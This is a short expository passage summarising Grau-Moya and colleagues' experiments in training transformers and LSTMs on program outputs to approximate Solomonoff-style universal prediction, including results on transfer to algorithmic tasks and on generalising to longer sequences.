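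Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on program outputs could handle other tasks. On 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers showed the most transfer, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the sources for which context tree weighting is optimal. The researchers take this transfer as evidence that program outputs contain reusable patterns, but say they cannot guarantee that the networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

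This approach does not require choosing a code for the weights, because the preference for short programs applies to the sequences. The trained network can still have millions of irregular weights and a very long description. A good result would show that networks can imitate universal prediction, but not that they generalise because they have short descriptions.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sequences of up to 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers usually did badly beyond the training length, probably because their way of encoding positions doesn't work well for positions they had not seen in training. The LSTMs did better. A predictor that had identified a short looping program could continue its output to any length, but the transformers usually could not, even though they matched the training data closely.
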